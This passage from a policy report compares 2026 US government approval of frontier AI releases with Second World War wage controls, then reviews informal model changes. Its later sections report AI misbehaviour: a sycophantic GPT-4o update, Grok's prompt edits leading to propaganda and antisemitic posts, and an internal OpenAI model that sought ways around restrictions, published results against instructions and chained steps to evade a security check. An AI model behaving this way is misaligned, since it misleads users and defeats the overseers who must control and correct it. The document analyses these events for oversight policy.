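Lutnick relied on export-control law. He sent an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Kessler told Congress that such a letter, unlike a licence application, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The government could therefore act quickly, and no other department had to agree before it took a product with hundreds of millions of users off the market.

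Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis is weak in several places. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. He also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Both require the government to show that something has been exported. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

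The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If someone can reproduce a model from enough of its answers, selling access to it begins to look like handing over the technology. The essay responds by comparing this with ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled person can recover a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison seems strong, though a court might accept that distillation is easier than recovering source code.

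Legion Legaltech, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to a legal overview on Mondaq, Anthropic was better placed to challenge the letter but chose to negotiate. This is understandable, since the talks took 18 days and a court case could easily have taken longer. But if negotiating is always quicker, courts may rarely decide whether the government has the power it is using.

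Section 3(c) of the June order did not protect Anthropic, because it limits only what officials may do under that section and Lutnick used older powers. Kessler, who had the power to impose licences, explicitly linked those powers to the order's voluntary pathway when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway.

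### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed its next model family, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. On 26 June OpenAI released the models to only about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the launch at the government's request and added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

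The other details come mostly from leaks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said the request came from two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology. The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", and that Lutnick had called him to warn against going ahead without the agreement of more agencies. In its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which describes notice rather than approval. The memo's version is probably closer to what happened, because Axios also reported that the government had to approve each customer.

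On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the models to everyone two days later. OpenAI said the government's leadership had given it the go-ahead, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The limited stage had lasted 13 days. Nobody involved has described a legal order like the one Anthropic received, and OpenAI's legal position if it had refused is unknown. But the request came within two weeks of the Fable directive, so Altman would have known the possible consequences of refusing.

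CNBC reported in July that the government had begun to decide which companies could use new frontier models early, a decision developers had previously made. Its article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), attributes this to two unnamed people and also quotes a White House official who said the government doesn't give approvals. That denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's mention of a green light, or with Lutnick's list of organisations that could have Mythos 5.

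### A framework that outsiders cannot read

In early August an official told CBS News that the voluntary framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that the text explicitly places no restriction on open models, whose weights anyone can download, after their release.

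By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large AI companies had seen it, while developers of open models had largely been left out. A large company could therefore plan its next release around rules that a smaller competitor had not seen. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed, among other unknowns, which models it covers and whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments.

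On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary September agreement on internal controls. They set dates for hiring outside auditors and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those dates concern how companies supervise themselves and don't show when a release needs government approval.

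The government's clearances in June and July applied to particular models. The June order doesn't require officials to publish a list of the models they review, so the public depends on companies and leaks to learn whether later models went through the process. Learning about an updated version of an already cleared model is even harder, because the update may not look like a release.

### Security, discretion and delay

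The administration's security case is stronger than its legal one. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that only safeguards prevent Fable 5's users from having the same abilities. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of these abilities. If the government waited for Congress to pass a law, it could act too late. Even a short delay in release gives banks and power companies time to repair their software. An unnamed official told Axios that Fable 5 should stay locked until the government had hardened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. This is a good argument for an emergency power, but not for keeping the rules for its use secret once the emergency has passed.

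Several critics accept the power to block releases but object to how the administration has used it. Transformer argues that society may well need licensing for truly dangerous models, but that the Fable directive was arbitrary because it came after release and rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that in November the company circulated a draft bill that would let only the Commerce Department halt a model and would require it to go through a federal judge.

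*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a power for Congress to overturn the restriction. Its main concern is favouritism. Under secret rules, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. It could also delay one company's model while clearing a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

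These examples are hypothetical, but the administration's history with Anthropic gives the worry some basis. The Defense Department had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Four months into that dispute, the administration sent Anthropic a licensing order with threats of prosecution, while it sent OpenAI a request. The difference could have an innocent explanation, since Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the order. But even if the administration treated the two companies alike, it can't show this without a published standard.

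Castro would reject an approval requirement even if its rules were published and a judge was involved. Writing before Trump signed the order, he argued that AI models are closer to software or publications than to drugs, and that American law mostly punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of licensing it in advance. He predicted that if companies needed permission, technical decisions would become political and developers would compete on their relations with regulators, while foreign developers would keep releasing models that anyone could download. He would rather give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with companies and put more effort into securing weak computer systems.

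The events of June fit his prediction about politics well. A source told Axios that the August framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The framework's treatment of open models also supports his point about foreign competitors, because it can do little to a Chinese developer that has already released its weights. His warning about slowness has less support so far. He cited aircraft safety reviews that take five to nine years, whereas Fable 5 was unavailable for under three weeks and GPT-5.6 stayed in its limited preview for 13 days. However, cabinet members handled both cases personally, so they are weak evidence of how long a routine review would take.

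His alternative, testing in partnership, also has a weakness, because somebody still has to decide what to do with the results. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government and other outsiders before the launch, but that cooperation didn't settle what should happen if somebody found a bypass afterwards.

### Which changes needed permission

A developer in the second half of 2026 would have had to infer the rules from one public order, two letters to a competitor and press reports about OpenAI. The table compares the requirements for different changes, based on those sources.

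| Change | Order of 2 June | Fable and Mythos directive | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Using a model inside the company | Nothing | A licence for foreign employees, which Lutnick waived for Mythos 5 on 26 June | Nothing reported |
| Releasing a new model | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | A licence for any foreign user, imposed after release | A limited launch at the government's request |
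| Adding customers | Voluntary consultation on the first partners | For Mythos 5 from 26 June, a place on the government's list | Approval of each customer, by press accounts |
| Retraining a released model | Unclear | Unclear; the letter identified the models by name | Unclear |
| Loosening a filter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Adding customers to a trial one at a time is normally an informal change, yet in June the government appears to have approved each new customer. Retraining a model or loosening its filter could affect its abilities or risks more, but developers had no public rule on whether those changes needed approval. A company might ask about every update, which would delay harmless repairs, or ask about none and risk a later objection. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval system "almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico, quoted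 by PYMNTS.

Anthropic has filled some of the gap with its own promises. It will give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It will also share any new safeguard it builds in response to a serious jailbreak, so that officials can test it. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a material advance, and the promises don't mention safeguards it later relaxes.

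Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their hacking benchmarks classified and still announce a public threshold, based on computing power or ability, that told developers whether to expect a review. Developers would also need to know which changes to a covered model would require another review.

Even a clear rule of this kind would not cover training or most internal use. The Fable directive affected use within Anthropic only because some of its employees were foreign. Under the letter, its American staff could have kept using both models for research, or training them further, for all 18 days. The June order lets a developer show officials a model that is still in development, but a company that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers needs no approval and does not have to tell officials about it.

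## Wartime wage control and the informal pay rise

From October 1942 until August 1945, most employers in the United States needed approval from the National War Labor Board to raise wages, whether or not anyone announced the rise. The Board had twelve members, four each for the public, employers and unions. *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization During World War II* (Chalmers and Derber, 1950) collects appraisals of the Board's work, mostly by people who had held senior posts in it. These contributors had inside knowledge of the system but were judging their own record.

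### Controlling only disputed wages

President Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board in January 1942 to settle labour disputes, after union and business leaders had promised to avoid strikes and lockouts during the war. At first the Board could rule on a wage only if the employer and the union disagreed about it. That July, in a steelworkers' case known as Little Steel, it limited general pay rises to 15% above January 1941 levels, about as much as living costs had risen by May 1942. The Board's *Wage Report to the President on the Wartime Relationship of Wages* (1945) explains that it wanted to stop wages and prices from pushing each other up any further.

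But the Board controlled only the wages that reached it through a formal procedure, so an employer who gave workers a 25% raise without a dispute didn't have to ask anyone. As workers became scarce, companies raised pay to keep the ones they had and attract others. Krost and Williams (1943) wrote in *Effects of "Hold the Line" Executive Order*, a memo for the chairman of the Federal Reserve, that by the autumn it was clearly inadequate to control only disputed wages. Chalmers and Derber's study also finds that these voluntary raises, together with rising farm prices, threatened to destroy price control.

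Britain did not require government approval of wages. In a chapter of Chalmers and Derber's study, the economist John Dunlop reports that British unions and employers held wages down effectively by showing restraint in collective bargaining. He points out that most British employers and workers belonged to organisations that bargained for whole industries and could speak for their members. American unions represented less than a third of workers outside farming when the war began. Restraint in collective bargaining could therefore do much less to hold down wages in the United States, where most workers had no collective agreement.

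### What "or otherwise" added

Congress passed the Stabilization Act on 2 October 1942, and the president signed Executive Order 9250 the next day. *Executive Order Providing for the Stabilizing of the National Economy* (Roosevelt, 1942) forbade wage increases from "voluntary agreement, collective bargaining, conciliation, arbitration, or otherwise" unless the Board had received notice and approved them. Wage cuts needed approval too.

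The four named routes all involve an agreement or a decision by an outsider, but many pay rises involve neither. A foreman in a workshop without a union might tell a good worker that he will earn five cents an hour more from Monday. The employer's lawyer could argue that nobody had bargained or agreed to anything. The words "or otherwise" rule out that argument by requiring approval however the rise came about. In a summary of its decisions, the National War Labor Board (1943) also described the rule as covering any change in wages "regardless of amount", although the order let the Board exempt small increases by general regulation.

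Roosevelt also defined pay broadly, so that employers couldn't avoid the rule by giving workers something other than a wage. The definition covered "all forms of direct or indirect remuneration", including bonuses, gifts, commissions and fees. It left out reasonable insurance and pension benefits, which gave employers one lawful way to compete for workers.

The Board also needed to know what a worker had earned before the controls began, and bonuses made this harder to establish. Under the order, a bonus paid before 16 September 1942 counted towards earlier pay only if the employer customarily paid one. If a company had given each worker $50 every Christmas for ten years, that bonus would count as part of its established pay. A company that had paid $50 for the first time that August couldn't use the payment to claim a higher starting level.

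The order left a large gap, however, because it controlled wage rates but not total earnings. A worker who put in ten more hours at the same rate took home more money without anyone's approval.

### Merit rises, promotions and benefits

Employers routinely give individual rises for good work or long service, and promote people into better-paid jobs. The Board issued general orders that permitted certain kinds of rise in advance, so that it did not have to examine every rise and promotion across American industry. A class of changes approved in advance is a safe harbour, since anyone who stays inside it needs no separate application.

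Krost and Williams list the main exemptions. The wage controls did not cover firms with eight or fewer employees. Larger firms could raise individual workers' pay for promotion, reclassification into another job, merit or length of service. They could also pay more under piece-work, incentive and training schemes.

These exemptions depended on the reason for a rise, so employers had a motive to give a reason that qualified. The Board strengthened that motive by applying the 15% limit to the average rise across a group of workers and leaving out increases for merit, promotion and reclassification. A company could therefore give everyone the full 15% and still pay some of them more on those grounds.

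In April 1943 Roosevelt tightened the rules with the "hold-the-line" order. Individual rises remained lawful if they had an acceptable reason, but now they also couldn't raise production costs appreciably or provide a reason to raise prices. An employer who promoted one machinist would easily meet the new condition, but one who promoted half the factory might not, even with a plausible reason for each promotion.

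The Board treated benefits more strictly. Even when a government conciliator helped a union and an employer settle a dispute over holidays or similar benefits, the settlement needed the Board's approval. Conciliators learned to pass such cases on quickly, because they lost face with both sides if the Board rejected a deal they had arranged.

In the Detroit tool and die trade, the Board made almost no allowance for individual cases. Small workshops had been raising pay indiscriminately to poach skilled workers from the big car plants. Late in 1942 the Board set a maximum rate for each main type of job and forbade employers to pay more for any reason. The only general exception was for workers who already earned more, who kept their higher rate only while they stayed in the same job. The rule was short enough for everyone in the trade to learn. Two inspectors checked nearly every workshop within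 a year, and the commission in charge reported that poaching had almost disappeared.

The main union had asked for the rule and made its members follow it, which helped a great deal. The building industry, by contrast, had many complicated rules, some of which the authorities didn't publish until after the war, and its unions had little sympathy for wage control. The Board barely tried to enforce the rules there. The comparison suggests that a simple limit is easier to enforce, but it cannot separate the effect of the simple rule from that of the union's support.

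### A rise disguised as a promotion

Suppose a factory employs 100 machinists in class B at $1.00 an hour, and class A machinists earn $1.15. The owner wants to stop his class B workers from leaving, but the Board has refused him a general rise. He therefore moves 60 of them into class A and leaves them at the same machines doing the same work. Each of the 60 now earns 15 cents more, so the average rise across all 100 is

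60 × $0.15 ÷ 100 = $0.09 an hour

The owner has given his class B workers an average rise of 9% without changing the rate for either class. On paper, the factory has made 60 promotions. To show otherwise, an inspector must find out what each machinist does and compare it with the job description.

This kind of evasion happened, and it was very hard to prove. Benjamin Aaron, the Board's former executive director, writes in the enforcement chapter of Chalmers and Derber's study that some large employers misclassified jobs and promoted workers excessively. The Board suspected the Hudson Naval Arsenal near Detroit of misclassifying workers. It sent every available inspector in the Detroit region, and others from elsewhere, to check the actual jobs of many hundreds of employees against the payroll. After several months they still couldn't cover the whole arsenal, so they examined samples.

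Most of the Board's enforcement cases concerned small restaurants, laundries, repair shops and similar businesses, whose violations were easier to see. The Board's final report said that large companies, with rare exceptions, had obeyed the rules. That may be true, but the Board's methods were much better at finding an open rise in a laundry than a false promotion in an arsenal. Aaron defends the focus on small businesses because leaving obvious violations unpunished would have encouraged general disregard for the law. He accepts that the larger firms' tactics may have done more immediate damage to wage control.

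An AI regulator that exempted routine maintenance would have to test what a model could do before and after each further round of training, much like the work of the inspectors at the arsenal.

### Nearly half a million applications

An employer who wanted a pay rise approved filled in a form, jointly with the union if there was one, and took it to a local office of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. Staff there returned incomplete forms and sent the rest to a regional board. An analyst compared the proposed rise with the Board's standards, and the regional board or its wage director then ruled on it. Either side could appeal.

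Between October 1942 and August 1945, employers filed 453,373 of these voluntary applications, and the Board disposed of 97% of them. It also had more than 20,000 disputes to settle. Its full-time staff peaked at only 2,613, and it had hired over 85% of them after the wage controls began. Many new analysts had never seen a company's wage structure before.

Employers could ask the local offices whether they needed approval, which kept the number of applications down. The offices received about 214,000 of these questions, and in roughly 60% of their rulings they told the employer it didn't need to apply.

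The wait was longest in the first year, largely because the Board had not decided what its standards meant. It could approve a rise to correct an "inequality", but nobody could say exactly what counted as one, and regional staff hesitated to use their own judgement. The backlog grew from about 5,000 cases in January 1943 to 26,000 in June.

The hold-the-line order worsened the backlog before the system improved. According to Emmett McNatt's chapter in Chalmers and Derber's study, decisions almost stopped until late May while applications accumulated. Krost and Williams, writing five days after the order, had reported that it immediately eliminated 10,000 cases by removing most of the grounds for a rise. Under a new directive, the Board then began to judge rises against ranges of normal pay for each job in each local area. This gave staff a clearer standard, but they had to collect wage figures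 for thousands of kinds of job and never finished.

By July 1945 the regional boards were deciding 68% of voluntary cases within a month, and only 12% took more than two months. They had reached this speed partly by letting their wage directors decide routine cases alone. The directors made 96% of regional decisions in the last year of the war, and applicants appealed against about 15% of the directors' decisions from mid-1943 onwards. The boards upheld only 34% of the decisions they reviewed on appeal. Some unions appealed automatically whenever they got less than they had asked for, but so many reversals suggest that the directors gave up some accuracy to decide faster.

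The Board could backdate a delayed rise, so workers eventually received the money. An AI developer can't recover months of lost work in the same way. But the Board received about 430 voluntary applications a day, so the 1,250 routine changes a year in this report's earlier example of five AI companies would equal about three days of its applications. Each change to a model might take far longer to judge than a pay rise, but the number of applications alone would not make an AI gate unworkable.

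### Disregarding the whole wage

The Board penalized employers mainly through the tax system. Under Roosevelt's order, government agencies had to disregard any unlawful wage when they worked out an employer's costs, so the employer couldn't deduct it from taxable profits, charge it to a government contract or use it to justify a higher price. Regulations issued later that month made clear that the penalty applied to the whole wage, not just the unlawful increase.

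The difference could be ruinous. Suppose an employer raised 100 workers from $1.00 to $1.05 an hour without approval, and they worked 40 hours a week for 16 weeks. The overpayment and the disregarded wages would be

Overpayment: 100 × 40 × 16 × $0.05 = $3,200

Disregarded wages: 100 × 40 × 16 × $1.05 = $67,200

If the company paid tax on its profits at 40%, it would owe another $26,880, more than eight times what it had overpaid in wages. Aaron argues that if the penalty had equalled the overpayment, many employers would have paid it cheerfully and kept the workers.

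The Board thought the full penalty too harsh for honest mistakes. From July 1943 it could recommend that the tax authorities reduce the penalty, and from December 1944 it could set the amount itself. In practice many penalties may not have exceeded the overpayment, but employers couldn't know that in advance. An employer was treated as having acted in good faith only if it applied for approval of the rise or withdrew any part the Board couldn't approve. At least 90% of violation cases ended in a settlement in which the employer admitted the breach and accepted the penalty.

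Enforcement started late because the Board was reluctant to police the controls. On 9 April 1943 its members voted unanimously to borrow government inspectors. Eleven days later, after realizing that the inspectors would visit workplaces to look for overpayment, they unanimously cancelled the plan. Two days after that they restored it by seven votes to five. The regional boards didn't receive complete instructions until autumn 1944, two years after the controls began. The number of inspectors peaked at only slightly more than 300.

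Members of the regional boards sometimes judged employers by their relations with the unions. One government lawyer recalled that when he recommended a mild penalty in his first case, the labour members accused him of colluding with the employer. In his second case he asked for the full penalty against a deliberate offender, and the labour members had it cut to 10%. He later realised that the first employer had no union and the second had always cooperated with one. Aaron nevertheless thinks employers and unions would have defied the penalties if their own representatives had not helped set them.

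The Board imposed penalties in 6,903 cases and disallowed about $19 million of wages for tax purposes, an average of roughly $2,750 a case. It never referred anyone for criminal prosecution, although deliberate offenders risked a year in prison. Aaron writes that nobody can estimate how many violations escaped notice, yet he believes the number stayed within "moderately satisfactory limits". The case figures count only the violations the Board found, so they can't support that belief. H. M. Douty provides better support in the same study's chapter on wages and prices, where he concludes that both were reasonably stable from the spring of 1943 until the end of the war despite very strong pressure.

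### Why earnings rose faster than wage rates

Between January 1941 and the end of the war, workers' average earnings rose by about twice the Little Steel limit of 15%. Living costs rose by at least 30% over that period, and Dunlop reports that average hourly and weekly earnings kept up with them, although a small minority of workers received only 15%.

Part of the gap came from rises that the Board approved on other grounds, such as very low pay. The rest was wage drift, the tendency of actual earnings to rise faster than official wage rates. Longer hours with overtime pay, real promotions and moves to better-paid jobs raised earnings lawfully. False promotions and secret rises also raised them.

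The Office of Economic Stabilization's *Information About the Government's Wage-Price Policy* (1946) reported that workers in many industries had suffered a severe loss of take-home pay after the war, because they had lost overtime and moved down to lower-paid jobs. This suggests that overtime had made up a substantial part of the wartime gain. The evidence on job changes is harder to interpret, since an employer who had promoted workers only on paper could also demote them on paper. None of these figures shows how much of the gap came from avoidance.

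### When unapproved rises became lawful

The government lifted most direct controls on wage increases when Japan surrendered in August 1945, but kept price controls. In October President Truman signed Executive Order 9651, *Amending Executive Order 9599, Providing for Assistance to Expanded Production*, which confirmed that an employer could raise wages first and ask for approval afterwards. An employer with approval could immediately use the higher cost to seek a higher price ceiling, while an employer without approval normally had to wait six months before the price authorities would take the increase into account.

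In February 1946 Truman tightened the rule on prices. An unapproved pay rise was still lawful in most industries, but an employer could not use it to support higher prices, or charge it to a government contract, for as long as the stabilisation laws lasted. The Office of Economic Stabilization explained that an employer who did not yet plan to raise prices would lose the right to seek approval later unless he sent a notice within 30 days of first paying the rise.

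The new policy also included safe harbours, which were benefits the government approved in advance up to a fixed limit. They covered up to six paid holidays a year, a week's paid vacation after one year of service and two weeks after five, and up to five cents an hour extra for a second shift or ten for a third. Employers could check these limits without having to judge whether a benefit was reasonable. A few changes still needed prior approval, including rises in the building industry, most pay rates for new jobs in new plants or departments, and all wage cuts.

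The government also changed how it measured whether workers had fallen behind the 33% rise in living costs since 1941. Under the October order, it compared that rise with the increase in average hourly earnings before overtime, but under the February policy it used basic wage rates instead. If a factory's rates had risen by 15% but promotions and merit rises had lifted hourly earnings by 33%, its workers would already have caught up under the October test. The February test would allow approval of a further rise of up to 18% of their 1941 rates, if their industry had no pattern of recent rises to follow.

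The lighter system involved much less work. The Board's successor received about 22,000 voluntary cases in ten months of 1946, or about 70 a day. But figures in Chalmers and Derber's study show that wages and prices rose quickly.

| Period | Treatment of unapproved rises | Manufacturing wage rates | Consumer prices | Wholesale prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 to February 1946 | Lawful; from October, could support higher prices after about six months | +6.1% | +0.2% | +1.9% |
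| February to June 1946 | Lawful, but could not support higher prices | +7.9% | +2.9% | +4.8% |
| June to November 1946 | Controls lapsed for over three weeks, returned in weaker form and ended in November | +3.5% | +14.2% | +23.7% |

Wage rates rose by about 14.5% in the ten months to June 1946, almost as much as the general rise Little Steel had allowed for the whole period since January 1941. Douty believes the end of comprehensive wage control contributed significantly to the collapse of price control, but he does not think any one cause explains it. The war was over, unions wanted to make up for lost overtime, and businesses were campaigning against price controls during a boom.

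The postwar penalty was also weaker by design, because it affected only employers who needed to charge a higher price or had a government contract. A company with large profits could pay an unapproved rise and absorb the cost. A similar AI rule might let a company change a model without approval but forbid it to sell the changed model to the government. A company that kept the model for its own research would then have no reason to apply for approval.

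## Informal changes at AI companies

AI companies can change a model without announcing it, much as wartime employers could raise pay. In 2025 and 2026, several changes made outside a formal launch or training decision went wrong and became publicly known. Most of the detail comes from the companies, which had an interest in presenting their mistakes as honest and their remedies as sufficient.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

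On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company did not proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. But the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

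OpenAI made the change in reinforcement learning, where it scores each answer on a weighted combination of signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how new weights can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 10% of the score, the totals are

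Honest: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

Flattering: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63

Training then favours honesty. If users' ratings count for 40%, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery, even though nobody has decided to make the model flatter anyone.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety checks, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial on its own, so a regulator who judged the changes one at a time would probably have approved them all.

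By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and compared it with the one used after the rollback.

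OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to let bad model behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good, and to announce even updates that seemed subtle.

### Edits to Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public on the social network X. In February 2025, an xAI employee instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Newsday (2025), co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users discovered the instruction when they asked Grok to show its reasoning (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI then removed it.

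At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited Grok's system prompt to make the chatbot give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and users noticed within hours. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review of prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how the edit had bypassed the review.

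xAI made two further changes in July. Over the 4 July weekend it openly edited the prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Late on 7 July it updated code that fed instructions to the bot. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI blamed the code update, which had restored discarded instructions. The update ran for 16 hours before the company switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

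The software developer Simon Willison noticed that one of the instructions xAI blamed for the July posts was missing from its published prompt history. He recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically, because its manual process was inadequate. The public record was therefore still incomplete two months after xAI had promised to open every prompt change to public review.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's experimental label

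On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which its chief AI technologist called part of the company's most intelligent model family (Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*). Google did not publish a model card, which normally describes a model and its safety tests. Within days it offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, according to TIME. On 3 April a Google product director said that the card was missing because the release was experimental, and that the company had already run safety tests.

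Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for major public releases that went beyond the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. After journalists and policy experts complained, Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added a 17-page document, which reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release.

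That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and promised no change of policy in the quoted statement. The wording of the promise to "publicly report" test results sets no deadline, which gives Google some defence. But the experimental label is hard to justify for a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

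Google had announced the model prominently, so this was a formal release, but it is relevant here because the company used a label to explain why its usual publication practice did not yet apply. A model may also keep the label permanently. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released it only as an experimental model.

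### A model used only inside OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once published results outside the company against its instructions. In another case, it used a series of steps to evade a security check that assessed each action separately.

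OpenAI noticed the failures through its monitoring and paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can halt it. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. The account doesn't give the dates of the pause or the share of misconduct that the monitor caught, so outsiders can't judge how much safer the model had become.

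After restoring access, OpenAI kept adjusting the monitor so it would interrupt staff less often. This is a routine change to a safeguard, like Anthropic's plan to make Fable 5's filter block fewer harmless requests. OpenAI reports that the adjustments did not weaken the safeguards and that it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. But a monitor that interrupts less often may miss more misconduct, and only OpenAI has the data to check whether this one does.

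### Which gates would have covered these changes

The table compares three possible gates. A release gate applies when a company publicly launches a new named model. A compute gate applies before a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. An effect test requires approval if a change substantially alters a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, whatever the company calls it. The companies' accounts include no compute figures, so the entries on compute are inferences from the kind of change.

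| Change | Release gate | Compute gate | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No, because the name stayed the same | Probably not | Yes in principle, but OpenAI's tests missed the effect |
| Grok prompt edits, February and May 2025 | No | No | Yes, but only if staff could not bypass it |
| Grok prompt and code updates, July 2025 | No | No | Yes, if xAI tested the whole system |
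| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Yes, unless the rule exempts experimental releases | Probably, but only before training | Yes |
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-horizon model, 2026 | No | Possibly, but only before training | Yes, though existing tests missed the failures |
| Adjusted monitor at OpenAI, 2026 | No | No | Only if it became substantially weaker |

A lower compute threshold would not change the table much. The MIRI draft's threshold of 10²² FLOP might have covered the GPT-4o update, but not the changes to Grok.

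The effect test covers the most changes, but a regulator using it might still have approved some of the harmful ones. Officials would probably have approved the GPT-4o update based on OpenAI's test results. To stop it, they would have had to ask for something OpenAI had not done, such as measuring sycophancy or following up on the testers' doubts. In the May incident at Grok, someone bypassed xAI's existing review process. Adding a legal duty would have helped mainly if it had led xAI to install a technical lock that kept unapproved prompts from going live.

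### Reasons to cover informal changes

Small changes can have large effects. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds, and the Grok incidents support his claim. An informal change can also reach as many people as a launch. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update over two days.

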